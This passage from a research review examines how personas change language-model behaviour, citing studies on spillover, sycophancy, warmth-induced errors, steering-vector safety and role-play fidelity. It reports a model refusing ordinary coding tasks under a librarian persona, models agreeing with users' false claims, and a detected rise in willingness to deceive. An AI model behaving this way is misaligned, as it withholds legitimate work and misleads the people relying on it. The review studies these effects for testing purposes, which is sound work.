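Ren and colleagues studied why a model chooses as if the user had a colour preference even when it has information that the user has none. They examined attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text as it processes later text, by blocking different routes through which the description of the user's risk attitude could reach the colour choice.

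Spillover fell by 72% to 88% when the researchers stopped the models from using the risk description while processing the answer options and the question. Stopping them from using it while processing the sentence about colour did not help, and spillover increased in four of the five models. The models thus seem to register the sentence about colour correctly, and the risk description seems to interfere later, when they compare the options.

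The intended effect uses the same route as the unintended changes. Blocking that route completely reduced the persona's effect on risk choices to about 3% of its original size. Blocking the most influential fifth of the attention components reduced the average distance on unrelated questions from 0.33 to 0.10, but it also roughly halved the intended effect. No setting gave both low spillover and a fully working persona in all five models.

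A stated preference outweighs the risk description, though the model still uses the description. On the colour questions, a strong stated preference moved the log-odds by roughly 6 to 37 towards the preferred colour. With that preference in the prompt, the risk persona moved them by less than 1, compared with 3 to 10 when the prompt declared indifference. A declaration of indifference supports neither option, so it does not counteract the persona.

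This may be why prohibitions rarely work. Of 31 cases where a persona had affected unrelated tasks in GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6, an instruction not to let it do so fixed 5. Another instruction, which limited the persona to decisions about risk or money and gave the user ordinary, understated tastes in everything else, fixed 23. Longer backstories did not help, and shifts remained in 41% to 71% of the original test cases.

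An assistant can reasonably be told to have ordinary tastes by default, but in a simulated population the same instruction replaces everyone who is indifferent with someone who prefers plain things. In some models, the instruction also wears off or fails from the start. Over ten-turn conversations, it kept spillover within the researchers' limit in only three of eight commercial models.

### The librarian who would not write code

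A persona's occupation can affect whether a model does a task at all. In July 2026, Salomon, Israel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts (*The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, 2026). One prompt had no persona, two described software engineers, and the fourth described Linnea, a research librarian whose biography didn't mention programming. Linnea was a control to test whether any persona of similar length would have the same effect as an engineer persona.

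Under this persona, 55 of Claude's 60 replies included a disclaimer that it was a librarian, not a programmer, and 12 contained no code. One began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." Claude's average share of software tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. The replies without code scored zero and account for about three-quarters of the drop. GPT-5.5 gave no disclaimers, and its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

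Claude apparently inferred how a librarian would respond if asked to fix a program, since the persona included no instruction to decline anything. Persona authors rely on the same kind of inference when they describe a model as an underwriter and hope this will make it cautious. A more detailed persona leads the model to infer more, including things the author never considered.

The finding is exploratory because Salomon and colleagues decided how to count disclaimers after seeing the replies, and they tested only one librarian persona on two models. When they treated the twelve tasks as the units of analysis, the difference in correctness between the models was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The evidence for the disclaimers is stronger, since they appeared in most replies to every task.

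The engineer personas did not improve Claude's code either, but baseline correctness was already so high that the study could hardly have detected an improvement. Ron, a minimalist persona, made replies 30% shorter and slightly less correct. According to his biography, his code is usually shorter than his colleagues', so the shorter replies may be ordinary instruction-following. Maya, a persona who likes structure, made replies 16% longer and lowered correctness to 0.87.

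### Experts who ignore the instructions

A persona that suits the task can have side effects too. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users assigned a role, such as "as a data scientist", and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable instructions, such as using exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase.

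In all eight models, the role made replies less likely to follow these instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the replies, so this result does not depend on anyone's judgement. Compliance fell more for instructions about the content of the reply than for those about its outer format. But six of the models gave clearly deeper expert answers with the role, according to a model that judged them. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, followed the instructions less often without gaining much depth.

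Ji and colleagues also report that personas led to more unsupported details, such as invented statistics. The effect was small overall, did not appear in two of the models, and disappeared after they adjusted for reply length. The personas seem to have made the models write longer replies, which can contain more unsupported details.

Expert personas can also reduce factual accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every expert persona tested lowered scores on the MMLU exam, and that the shortest lowered them least. The paper suggests this may be because a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

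Training can change behaviour that neither the persona nor the training data mentions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports how models trained to speak as a person replied to 40 messages from users in distress. Even the neutral version, which had none of the beliefs under study, suggested seeking help less often than the original model, by 33 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 23 in Qwen3 8B. In a third model the fall was 10 points, which could be chance. A friend who answers a sad message may just sympathise, whereas an assistant usually mentions a doctor or a helpline. A model trained to sound like a friend may lose that habit without its developers noticing.

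### Warmth and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, studied a warm persona, which many companies want. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

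Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was nearly 12 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Training on almost any new data might have raised error rates, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

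Most of this would not have shown up on standard tests. As with the preference-trained models described earlier, scores for general ability hardly changed, except that the smallest model's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They retained their factual knowledge but were less likely to contradict someone. All five models are now old, and newer ones may have fewer of these problems when made warm.

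### The alignment floor

How much a persona can make a model give in to users may depend more on the model than on the persona. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite, which they describe as having lighter safety training. They used seven persona conditions: no persona, one for each Big Five trait, and a sceptic. The 1,800 runs covered five kinds of task and included two other prompting methods for comparison.

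In the sycophancy task, a user confidently asserted something false, and the model either corrected it or agreed. These are the rates of agreement, starting with the persona under which Nova Lite agreed most often:

| Persona | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 50% | 15% |
| Neurotic | 45% | 20% |
| Open | 45% | 15% |
| Conscientious | 40% | 15% |
| Agreeable | 35% | 15% |
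| No persona | 30% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues define the alignment floor as the level of alignment that a model keeps whatever its persona. To estimate it, they subtract the lowest sycophancy rate from the highest:

$$\Delta = \max_p S(p) - \min_p S(p)$$

where $S(p)$ is the rate under persona $p$. They treat a range below 10 percentage points as safe for customisation. Claude's range is 5 points and Nova's is 45. In Nova, the agreeable persona caused the smallest increase of the five traits, while the bold, assertive extravert caused the largest. A persona's name is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Nor do the effects on one model predict those on the other. Across 35 combinations of persona and task, the correlation between the two was 0.006.

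The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because each percentage is based on only 20 questions. The extravert gave 10 wrong answers and the model with no persona gave 6, a difference well within chance. For the sceptic, the reported p-value of 0.046 is one-sided, and the more usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues reply that all five traits raised sycophancy in Nova, and that the probability of this happening by chance is 3.1%. But their calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, when they all share a baseline. If the true rates were the same for all five traits and for no persona, the baseline would still be the lowest about one time in six.

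The 10-point limit is also too strict for a test of this size. If a model agreed with false claims 30% of the time under every persona, the highest and lowest of seven measured rates would still differ by about 28 points on average with 20 independent questions per persona. Reducing that difference to 5 points would take roughly 600 questions per persona. Claude's steadier rates suggest that its answers depended mostly on the question, which would reduce the noise, but not enough to justify the limit.

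The sceptic persona also needs further testing before anyone relies on it, because every claim in the task was false and a model that disagreed with everything would score perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing a sceptical instruction underneath whatever persona the user chooses, but they did not test the combination.

### Safety depends on how the persona gets in

A safety result for a prompted persona may not apply to a steered one. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same Big Five personas through prompts and through steering vectors, and measured how often each model produced unsafe replies to harmful requests. With prompting, the personas' risk rankings were largely similar across models, but those rankings did not predict the results under steering.

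The more dangerous method also differed by model. One model was much less safe under steering, while others were less safe under prompting. Some personas that sound considerate were among the safest as prompts but among the least safe as steering vectors. A partial explanation is that a steering vector shifts a model's activations regardless of what the trait means in ordinary language, and can overlap with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. A persona's considerate description is therefore no evidence that a vector built from it is safe.

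### Tests to run before using a persona

Each test below should use the persona in the form users will encounter, whether that is a prompt, a trained model or a vector, and compare it with the same model without a persona.

**Unrelated choices.** *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from epidemiology called a negative control outcome. The tester adds a question whose answer should stay the same and treats any change as a warning. The method also helps when the persona stays fixed and the situation changes. For example, a model simulating a 30-year-old man may start portraying him as a serious athlete when he talks to a technical fitness coach, because it infers who would be having that conversation. If he then rates the coach highly, the rating comes from a different person than the one the researcher described. Asking both versions of the man about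 facts that a coach cannot change, such as race, can expose the difference.

To reduce the bias, Lin and colleagues also propose asking simulated users for relevant details, picking one answer at random, and writing it into the persona in every condition. Details closely connected to the study reduced the bias, while others had mixed effects and sometimes made it worse. The method works poorly when the detail is that the user has no preference, because of the neutrality gap.

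The number of runs also affects the measured distance. When a model picks each of two options half the time, 20 runs per persona produce an average distance of about 0.13 by chance, nearly as large as the 0.15 threshold. With 200 runs, the average falls to about 0.04. With an open model, the tester can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs.

**Ability.** Tests of each persona should include both an ability benchmark and the work the model will do in practice. A multiple-choice exam would probably have missed the problem with the librarian persona, because it doesn't involve writing a program. The tests should count the replies that complete the task and include a few instructions that a script can check.

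**Refusals.** A persona can make a model refuse more or less often, so testers should check harmful and harmless requests separately. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more attacks, which is an improvement only if they still answer harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines refusals of harmless tasks, such as judging whether a text is polite from a persona's point of view. It finds that these refusals vary with the model and with how strictly the prompt demands an answer, so testers should use several wordings.

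A test for sycophancy can have a simulated user assert both true and false claims, so that a persona cannot pass by always disagreeing. It can also repeat some of the false claims with a sentence in which the user says they are sad, because the gap between the warm models and the originals was widest when users expressed emotions alongside false beliefs.

**Open-ended replies.** Fixed tests only find problems that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's full replies before and after a change, proposes plain-language descriptions of the differences, and checks each one statistically. It detected promotional content and a greater willingness to use deception, neither of which showed up clearly in scores based on one-word answers. When the change was narrow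 (removing knowledge about Harry Potter), almost none of the proposed differences on two of the benchmarks passed the statistical check. A tester without such a tool can do a rough version by reading a few dozen pairs of replies without knowing which came from the persona.

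## Whether the effect survives new wording, models and situations

A persona test gives a result for one model, one prompt and one kind of task. The size of the effect depends on the model's weights and the rest of the prompt, so it can change when the model is updated or the prompt is reworded, even if the new wording means the same to a human reader. In an extreme case, the openness adjectives used by Hartley and colleagues made GPT-4o bolder and Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious.

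Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so it helps to know which changes matter most.

### How post-training changes persona effects

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured how 57 persona attributes affect the answers of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attributes range from age and religion to sleep quality and risk tolerance. Each prompt combined one short statement, such as "You accept moderate risk", with a question that had two possible answers. The questions covered opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour. They measured each attribute's effect as the change in the log-odds of an answer when only that attribute changes.

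The researchers measured these effects in seven models before and after post-training, and calculated the gain, which is the effect after post-training divided by the effect before. If changing the stated risk tolerance moves the log-odds by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 in the assistant made from it, the gain is 2. A gain below 1 means that the model responds less to the attribute after post-training. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

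To find out whether such differences are predictable, Zhou and colleagues fitted gains on 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new ones. They compared one shared gain for all attributes with a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations. Leaving aside the weights that balance the categories, the score is

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum y^2}$$

where $y$ is a measured effect and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0.

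The shared gain alone scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Separate gains did better in six of the seven models, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two, OLMo-3 (3.1 percentage points) and Qwen2.5 (1.3 points). Even in OLMo-3, separate gains reduced the typical error only from 1.05 to 1.01 in log-odds. Post-training changes some attributes more than others, but the shared gain describes most of the predictable change in these models.

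### Borrowing a pattern from another model

How post-training affected each attribute in one model was a poor guide to how it affected them in another. Zhou and colleagues tested all 42 possible transfers between seven models. In each, they took the separate gains for each attribute from one model, multiplied them all by one number adjusted to suit the new model, and predicted the new model's effects. In 40 of the 42 transfers, these predictions were worse than those from a single gain shared by all attributes, and the difference was statistically significant in 29.

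Borrowing the pattern of gains from an old model can increase the error for a new one. Suppose the old model has gains of 1.1 for risk tolerance and 0.9 for patience, and the new model has gains of 0.9 and 1.1. The two patterns have an uncentred correlation of 0.98 because all four gains are close to 1. A shared gain of 1 misses each true value by 0.1. The borrowed pattern misses by about 0.2 even after the best rescaling, so its squared error is almost four times as large.

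Adding a second adjustable number, which can shrink the borrowed differences between attributes, removed the significant losses. But the typical benefit over a shared gain was then only 0.03 percentage points. The final predictions depended almost entirely on the fresh data from the new model, so someone who saw only those predictions might wrongly conclude that the pattern had transferred.

Some of the other comparisons in the study show how much of an old measurement remains useful after different kinds of change. Here the prediction is simply the old effects multiplied by one number:

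| What changed | Score of the old effects after one rescaling |
|---|---|
| The last stage of post-training | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| An earlier stage, preference training with DPO | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Only the worked examples in the prompt | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| The wording of the prompt | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| The model itself | 0.38 to 0.70, typically 0.47 |

The rows come from different sets of models and questions, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that how well persona effects carry over to a new model depends on what kind of change was made. A last round of training left the effects almost unchanged in the three model families tested, but measurements from one model poorly predicted the effects in another. The best score in the bottom row, 0.70, came from Tülu and Llama 3.1, two assistants made from the same base model. Users of commercial models usually can't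 tell which kind of update they have received.

### Rewording the prompt

The reworded prompt in this study described the persona as a survey respondent and asked the model to predict that person's answer, instead of addressing the model as "you". In all six pairs of base model and assistant tested this way, refitting the gains on new questions predicted the effects better than rescaling the old pattern, by 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points. When the old pattern had two adjustable numbers, refitting was significantly better in only three pairs, and the old pattern was still clearly useful in Qwen3.

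When Zhou and colleagues changed the wording and the examples together, the old and new gains had uncentred correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. After they subtracted the average gain, which both patterns share, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The uncentred correlations alone would have hidden how much the pattern of gains changed.

The overall strength of persona effects can also change. In the Qwen3 assistant, the effects measured before rewording scored only 0.28 afterward, but multiplying them all by the same number raised the score to 0.81. A researcher who reused the original effects would have correctly identified which attributes matter most but badly misjudged the size of their effects.

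Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Each question came after four worked examples. When only these examples changed, the old pattern still improved on a shared gain in four of the six pairs. When the prompt named a different country, the old pattern remained useful in all five models tested, though that test covered only 16 attributes. All the prompts were in English.

Adding more text about the persona may matter more than either. When the researchers put a single trait statement into a full profile, its effect in base models was 2% to 10% of what it had been alone. Effects this small are hard to measure precisely, but a sentence that makes a persona cautious by itself may have very little effect within a long biography.

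All of these results come from small models that had to choose between two letters. They don't show how a persona affects a longer task, where the model has to decide what to do next.

### The story around the task

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, studied such tasks by writing three detective-like games with the same rules but different stories. The model investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company, or a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game it can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move to another place, and must solve four stages in order. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b) played 1,890 sessions under ten personas, such as a methodical reader and someone who learns through conversation.

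The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the crime game. These habits resemble what people do in stories about doctors, technicians and detectives. More reading went with more success in the computer game. But in two of the three models, more talking went with less success in the medical game, and more testing went with less success in the crime game.

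Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but the personas' effects rarely carried over to other games. A program trained to recognise the ten personas by their behaviour in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which stories and personas the researchers picked. Some of the personas contrast with each other, such as a quick skimmer and a careful reader, but others are similar, such as one who reads carefully and verifies and one who seeks evidence from several sources. A set of only clear opposites might have had a larger effect relative to the story's.

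Personas whose descriptions pointed to a particular action were the most consistent across games. To test whether the wording was responsible, Wang and colleagues rewrote the sociable persona, changing "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "values collaborative epistemic exchange". They measured consistency as the average correlation between the persona's behaviour in different games, after removing what was typical of each game. The sociable persona's consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01. After a similar rewrite, the consistency of a second persona, which examines every available resource, fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

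This supports naming actions in a persona, but the rewritten version is also much harder to understand, and plain abstract wording might have done less harm. The number of action words in a description did not reliably predict which personas would carry over. For example, the persona that examines everything has four but ranked ninth of ten in the main comparison.

GPT-4o's response to direct orders also varied with the story. When told to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, the model usually increased that type's share, but the share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. In the crime game, an order to run more tests had no detectable effect, perhaps because the model was already running about as many as it could.

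### A hospital committee with a different chair

A persona can have a large effect when the situation stays the same. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spinal surgery department in which seven agents discuss a patient and the chair decides. The 20 patients came from published reports and had degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once, reused them word for word, and changed only the instructions for the chair and its deputy.

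They wrote each persona in two ways. One consisted of rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections. The other described only character, such as a chair whose self-esteem depends on being right. They also replaced the model behind the chair and deputy, and separately reworded the rules, on a subset of ten cases. These are the shares of runs in which the chair decided to operate immediately:

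| Setting | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, all 20 cases | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Traits only, all 20 cases | 57% | 40% | 78% | 15% |
| Rules, ten cases | 60% | 60% | 97% | 3% |
| The same ten cases, another model | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| The same ten cases, reworded rules | 50% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The autocratic and avoidant effects kept their direction in every setting. The consultative persona made no clear difference in the main experiment, so there was little effect to replicate. The two replications had only one run per case and persona, which makes their exact percentages uncertain, and the rewording kept the same rules. The comparison therefore shows that the effects of two opposite personas can persist under moderate changes, but it doesn't show that every persona's effect would.

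The choice of outcome also affects how strong the personas' effect seems. The chair still planned surgery in 88% to 100% of runs, and when surgery wasn't immediate, it was usually planned for after further tests. Recording only whether the patient would eventually have an operation would have shown almost no effect.

Some behaviours were rare or absent unless the prompt specified them. Under the rules, the avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs, compared with 7.5% when the prompt described only its anxious character. The autocratic chair's plans lacked a backup in 60% of runs under the rules and in none with traits alone. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage behaviour that breaks clinical norms unless the model is instructed to do it. They also cite Wang and colleagues' finding that action words help a persona carry over. However, the rules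 included direct instructions for several of these behaviours, so part of the difference is ordinary instruction-following.

### When the persona and the default agree

A persona can appear to carry over perfectly because it matches how the model already behaves. If an assistant is cautious by default, a cautious persona will seem to work in every new situation, even if it has no effect on the assistant's decisions.

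In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one 50% to 70% of the way through, and let a model play the characters from there. Each character had a detailed card listing its traits, values, relationships, goals and memories. Six current models played all 40 stories.

At each important decision, the researchers removed the card but kept the character's name, the facts and the story so far, and asked the same model to act again. A separate model rated how forcefully the character behaved in both actions on a five-level scale: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line through force, threats, theft or deception. It also judged which one or two levels the card called for, without seeing what the character did.

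An action inside this range counts as adherence. Efficacy is stricter, because the action must also be at a different level from the one the model chose without the card. With GPT-5.5, 86 of every 100 actions fitted the card. But 74 of 100 fitted it even when the card was missing, so a persona that did nothing would still have scored 74. Only 17 of 100 both fitted the card and differed from the default. The pattern was similar in most of the models:

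| Model | Fits the card, with the card | Fits the card, without the card | Fits and differs from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

Gemini adhered to its cards as well as Claude did, but the cards changed far fewer of its decisions.

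The characters described themselves accurately in interviews during the story, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. One character, Isolde, believes that her supremacy matters more than any moral limit. She said so in every interview and got a perfect score for traits, but when her card called for a forceful act, she chose a more cautious one, as the model did without the card. Across all characters, the interview score for traits had almost no correlation with how often the card changed decisions (−0.22 to 0.09).

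The default was usually cautious. When a card called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when the card called for pressing on or anything weaker. Only 7 of the 240 stories ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 human originals resolved their main conflict.

The efficacy figures may be too low for two reasons. The story so far, written with the card in place, could still influence the model after the card was removed, and two different actions at the same level of force count as no change. Ordinary variation between runs could make the figures too high. One judge model made all the ratings, and the analysis includes only characters that passed the interviews.

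Comparing two opposite personas, such as a cautious one and a daring one, avoids most of the problem because they cannot both match the model's default behavior. A tester using only one persona should look for decisions that the model would make differently without it.

### Repeated runs and long conversations

Repeating a test shows how much the answers vary, but consistent answers don't necessarily mean the persona is good. In the simulated hospital, three runs of a case gave the same decision in 50% of cases with no persona, 85% with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant one.

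Chance would produce most of this increase. If a chair operates immediately in 93% of runs regardless of the patient, three runs will all agree about $0.93^3 + 0.07^3$, or 80%, of the time. Using the exact shares, Bai and colleagues calculated chance agreement of 81% for the autocratic chair and 86% for the avoidant one, close to what they observed. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 with the autocratic chair and 0.31 with the avoidant one.

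One patient had signs of both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair with no persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The real doctors also performed that operation, but the patient kept getting worse and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. The autocratic chair's consistency made its decision look more certain than the evidence justified.

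Models' self-descriptions also vary. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models personality questionnaires, shuffling the questions into 250 different orders (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*). Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. That is a moderate spread, equal to answering 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the other time. Letting models reason first usually made their answers less consistent. Compared with the default assistant, models answered more consistently when playing a Buddhist monk and less consistently when playing a persona based on schizophrenia.

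Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable and larger models less variable. The larger group had only four models. The study also did not measure behaviour, so it can't show whether the models' choices vary in the same way.

The kind of task matters too. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, had five models express the same personas in surveys, essays, social media posts, single answers and short chats, with five runs each. They scored inconsistency from 0, when every response points to the same trait, to 1, when the responses are evenly spread:

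| Kind of persona | Inconsistency, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Personality | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Political views | 0.36 to 0.70 |

Political personas scored worst partly because Reusens and colleagues counted neutral answers as inconsistent, and many questions, such as those about favourite music, gave the personas no chance to show their political views. Antagonistic and careless characters were also harder to maintain than agreeable and careful ones, which fits models' tendency to revert to their default assistant character.

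The chats in that study included only two replies from the persona. *ANIMASK* has better evidence on long interactions because its stories typically last 18 rounds. The median change in interview scores over a story was zero for all six models. But the software put the full card into every prompt, which many chat applications don't do. When GPT-5.5 had to infer the character from the story alone, its answers moved away from the card as the text grew longer. Repeating the persona may therefore help keep a model's answers consistent with the card, but the decisions in the same stories show that this isn't enough to make the model act in character.

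### When to measure again

The evidence supports a different response to each kind of change:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New worked examples or another country in the prompt | Keep the old results, but check the overall strength on a few questions |
| New wording, or a different way of addressing the model | Measure again |
| A different model, or an update of unknown size | Measure again, including the default without a persona |
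| A new kind of task or a new story around it | Measure again in the new setting, even if the available actions are the same |
| A longer biography or conversation | Test with the full text in place |

Trained personas need the same checks, since a new system prompt can weaken or even reverse the effect of training.

The rewording experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the best guide to how much new data is needed. They tried different numbers of new questions per attribute in 12 combinations of model and prompt. With 8 questions, adjusting the old pattern with two numbers usually worked better than estimating new gains, even when the estimation method limited extreme values. With 32 questions, the new estimates were better in 11 of the 12 combinations, and with 64 they were better in all of them. The old pattern was of little use by then, since pulling the new estimates towards it worked no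 better than pulling them towards one common gain.

Measuring all 57 attributes with 64 questions each takes about 36,700 prompts for a base model and its assistant. Testing a single pair of opposite personas takes only 384 prompts, which cover 64 questions with each persona and with none, in both orders of the answers. That is enough for an open model, but a closed one needs several runs of each prompt. Switching to a different model may also require more questions, because the experiment tested these numbers of questions only for changes to the prompt.

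## Whether the induced behaviour resembles human behaviour

A model can resemble people in one respect but not another. The foraging agents, for example, compromised but hardly reciprocated. How human-like a model looks also depends on whether it is compared with the average of a group, the spread within the group, or one person's choices.

### Averages, spread and individuals

Suppose five people each make ten choices between a safe and a risky option, and three models try to reproduce the number of safe choices each person made. The numbers are invented:

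| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eva | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.9 |

All three models get the average exactly right. Model A gives the same answer for everyone, so its answers have no spread. Model B has the right spread but assigns the answers to the wrong people, so Ana, the boldest of the five, comes out as the most cautious. Only model C's answers separate the cautious people from the bold ones, although the differences are too small.

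A simple error score can hide these differences. Model A, which ignores individuals, is off by 1.6 choices per person, while model B, which varies its answers, is off by 3.2. Model A looks twice as good because a guess near the middle is never very wrong. Correlation shows whether a model ranks people correctly (0.89 for model C and −1 for model B), but it does not show whether the answers are all too high or too low. A test of individual prediction therefore needs both measures and a baseline, such as giving everyone the most common answer.

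### Nearly 26 million human responses

The largest test of individual prediction comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, every trial and every response. The researchers gave these transcripts to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and recorded the probability each model assigned to the person's next response.

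The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response on trial $i$, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone picks the safe option in seven trials out of ten. A model that gives the safe option a probability of 70% every time scores 0.61, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.39. Both models predict the safe option every time and are right seven times, but the second scores worse because 99% is far above the rate at which the person chose that option.

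Post-training made the score worse in almost every comparison between a base model and the assistant made from it. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Overconfidence can't fully explain it, because the assistants' most probable answers also matched people's responses less often. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the mental shortcuts that people use.

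The gap has also grown with each generation of Qwen models trained to follow instructions, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations. A newer assistant therefore does not necessarily simulate a participant better.

To test personas, the researchers put an interview with the participant before the transcript. The interview gave the person's age, gender, nationality and education, and any clinical diagnosis or questionnaire results on record. The effect on prediction was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

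This is good evidence that a factual profile adds little to what a model can already infer from the transcript. But the models could infer a lot, since each transcript showed the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. A profile might help more when the model has no other information about the person, as in most simulations.

Post-training makes models less human-like in some kinds of task, but not all. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also did better in at least 94% of comparisons with each persona prompt, whether the prompt described a naive, expert,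 fair, selfish or emotional player.

The result reversed in one-shot games, where the post-trained models won by about four to one, and in simple lotteries, where they won by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues argue that people stay closer to textbook solutions in such tasks, whereas in longer games they retaliate, return favours and react to what has happened. Binz and colleagues found some loss in every domain, so the two studies don't fully agree. This may be partly because Shapira and colleagues scored one-shot games and lotteries by correlating the models' probabilities with the share of people choosing each option, which doesn't penalise overconfidence.

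### Matching a group

Personas have reproduced the behaviour of groups better than that of individuals. In the ultimatum game, for example, simulated responders came closer to the human pattern when they were given measured traits. However, the versions of a model that respond most to personas often fit survey data worse.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tested how well 45 models could predict the way a described group divides between the answers. They used the total variation distance, the measure of spillover described earlier, and compared each model with an equal split:

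$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P, Q)}{\text{TV}(P, U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the distribution of people's answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction, and $U$ gives every option the same share. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an equal split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than an equal split. Instruction training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. Extra reasoning before the answer did not help.

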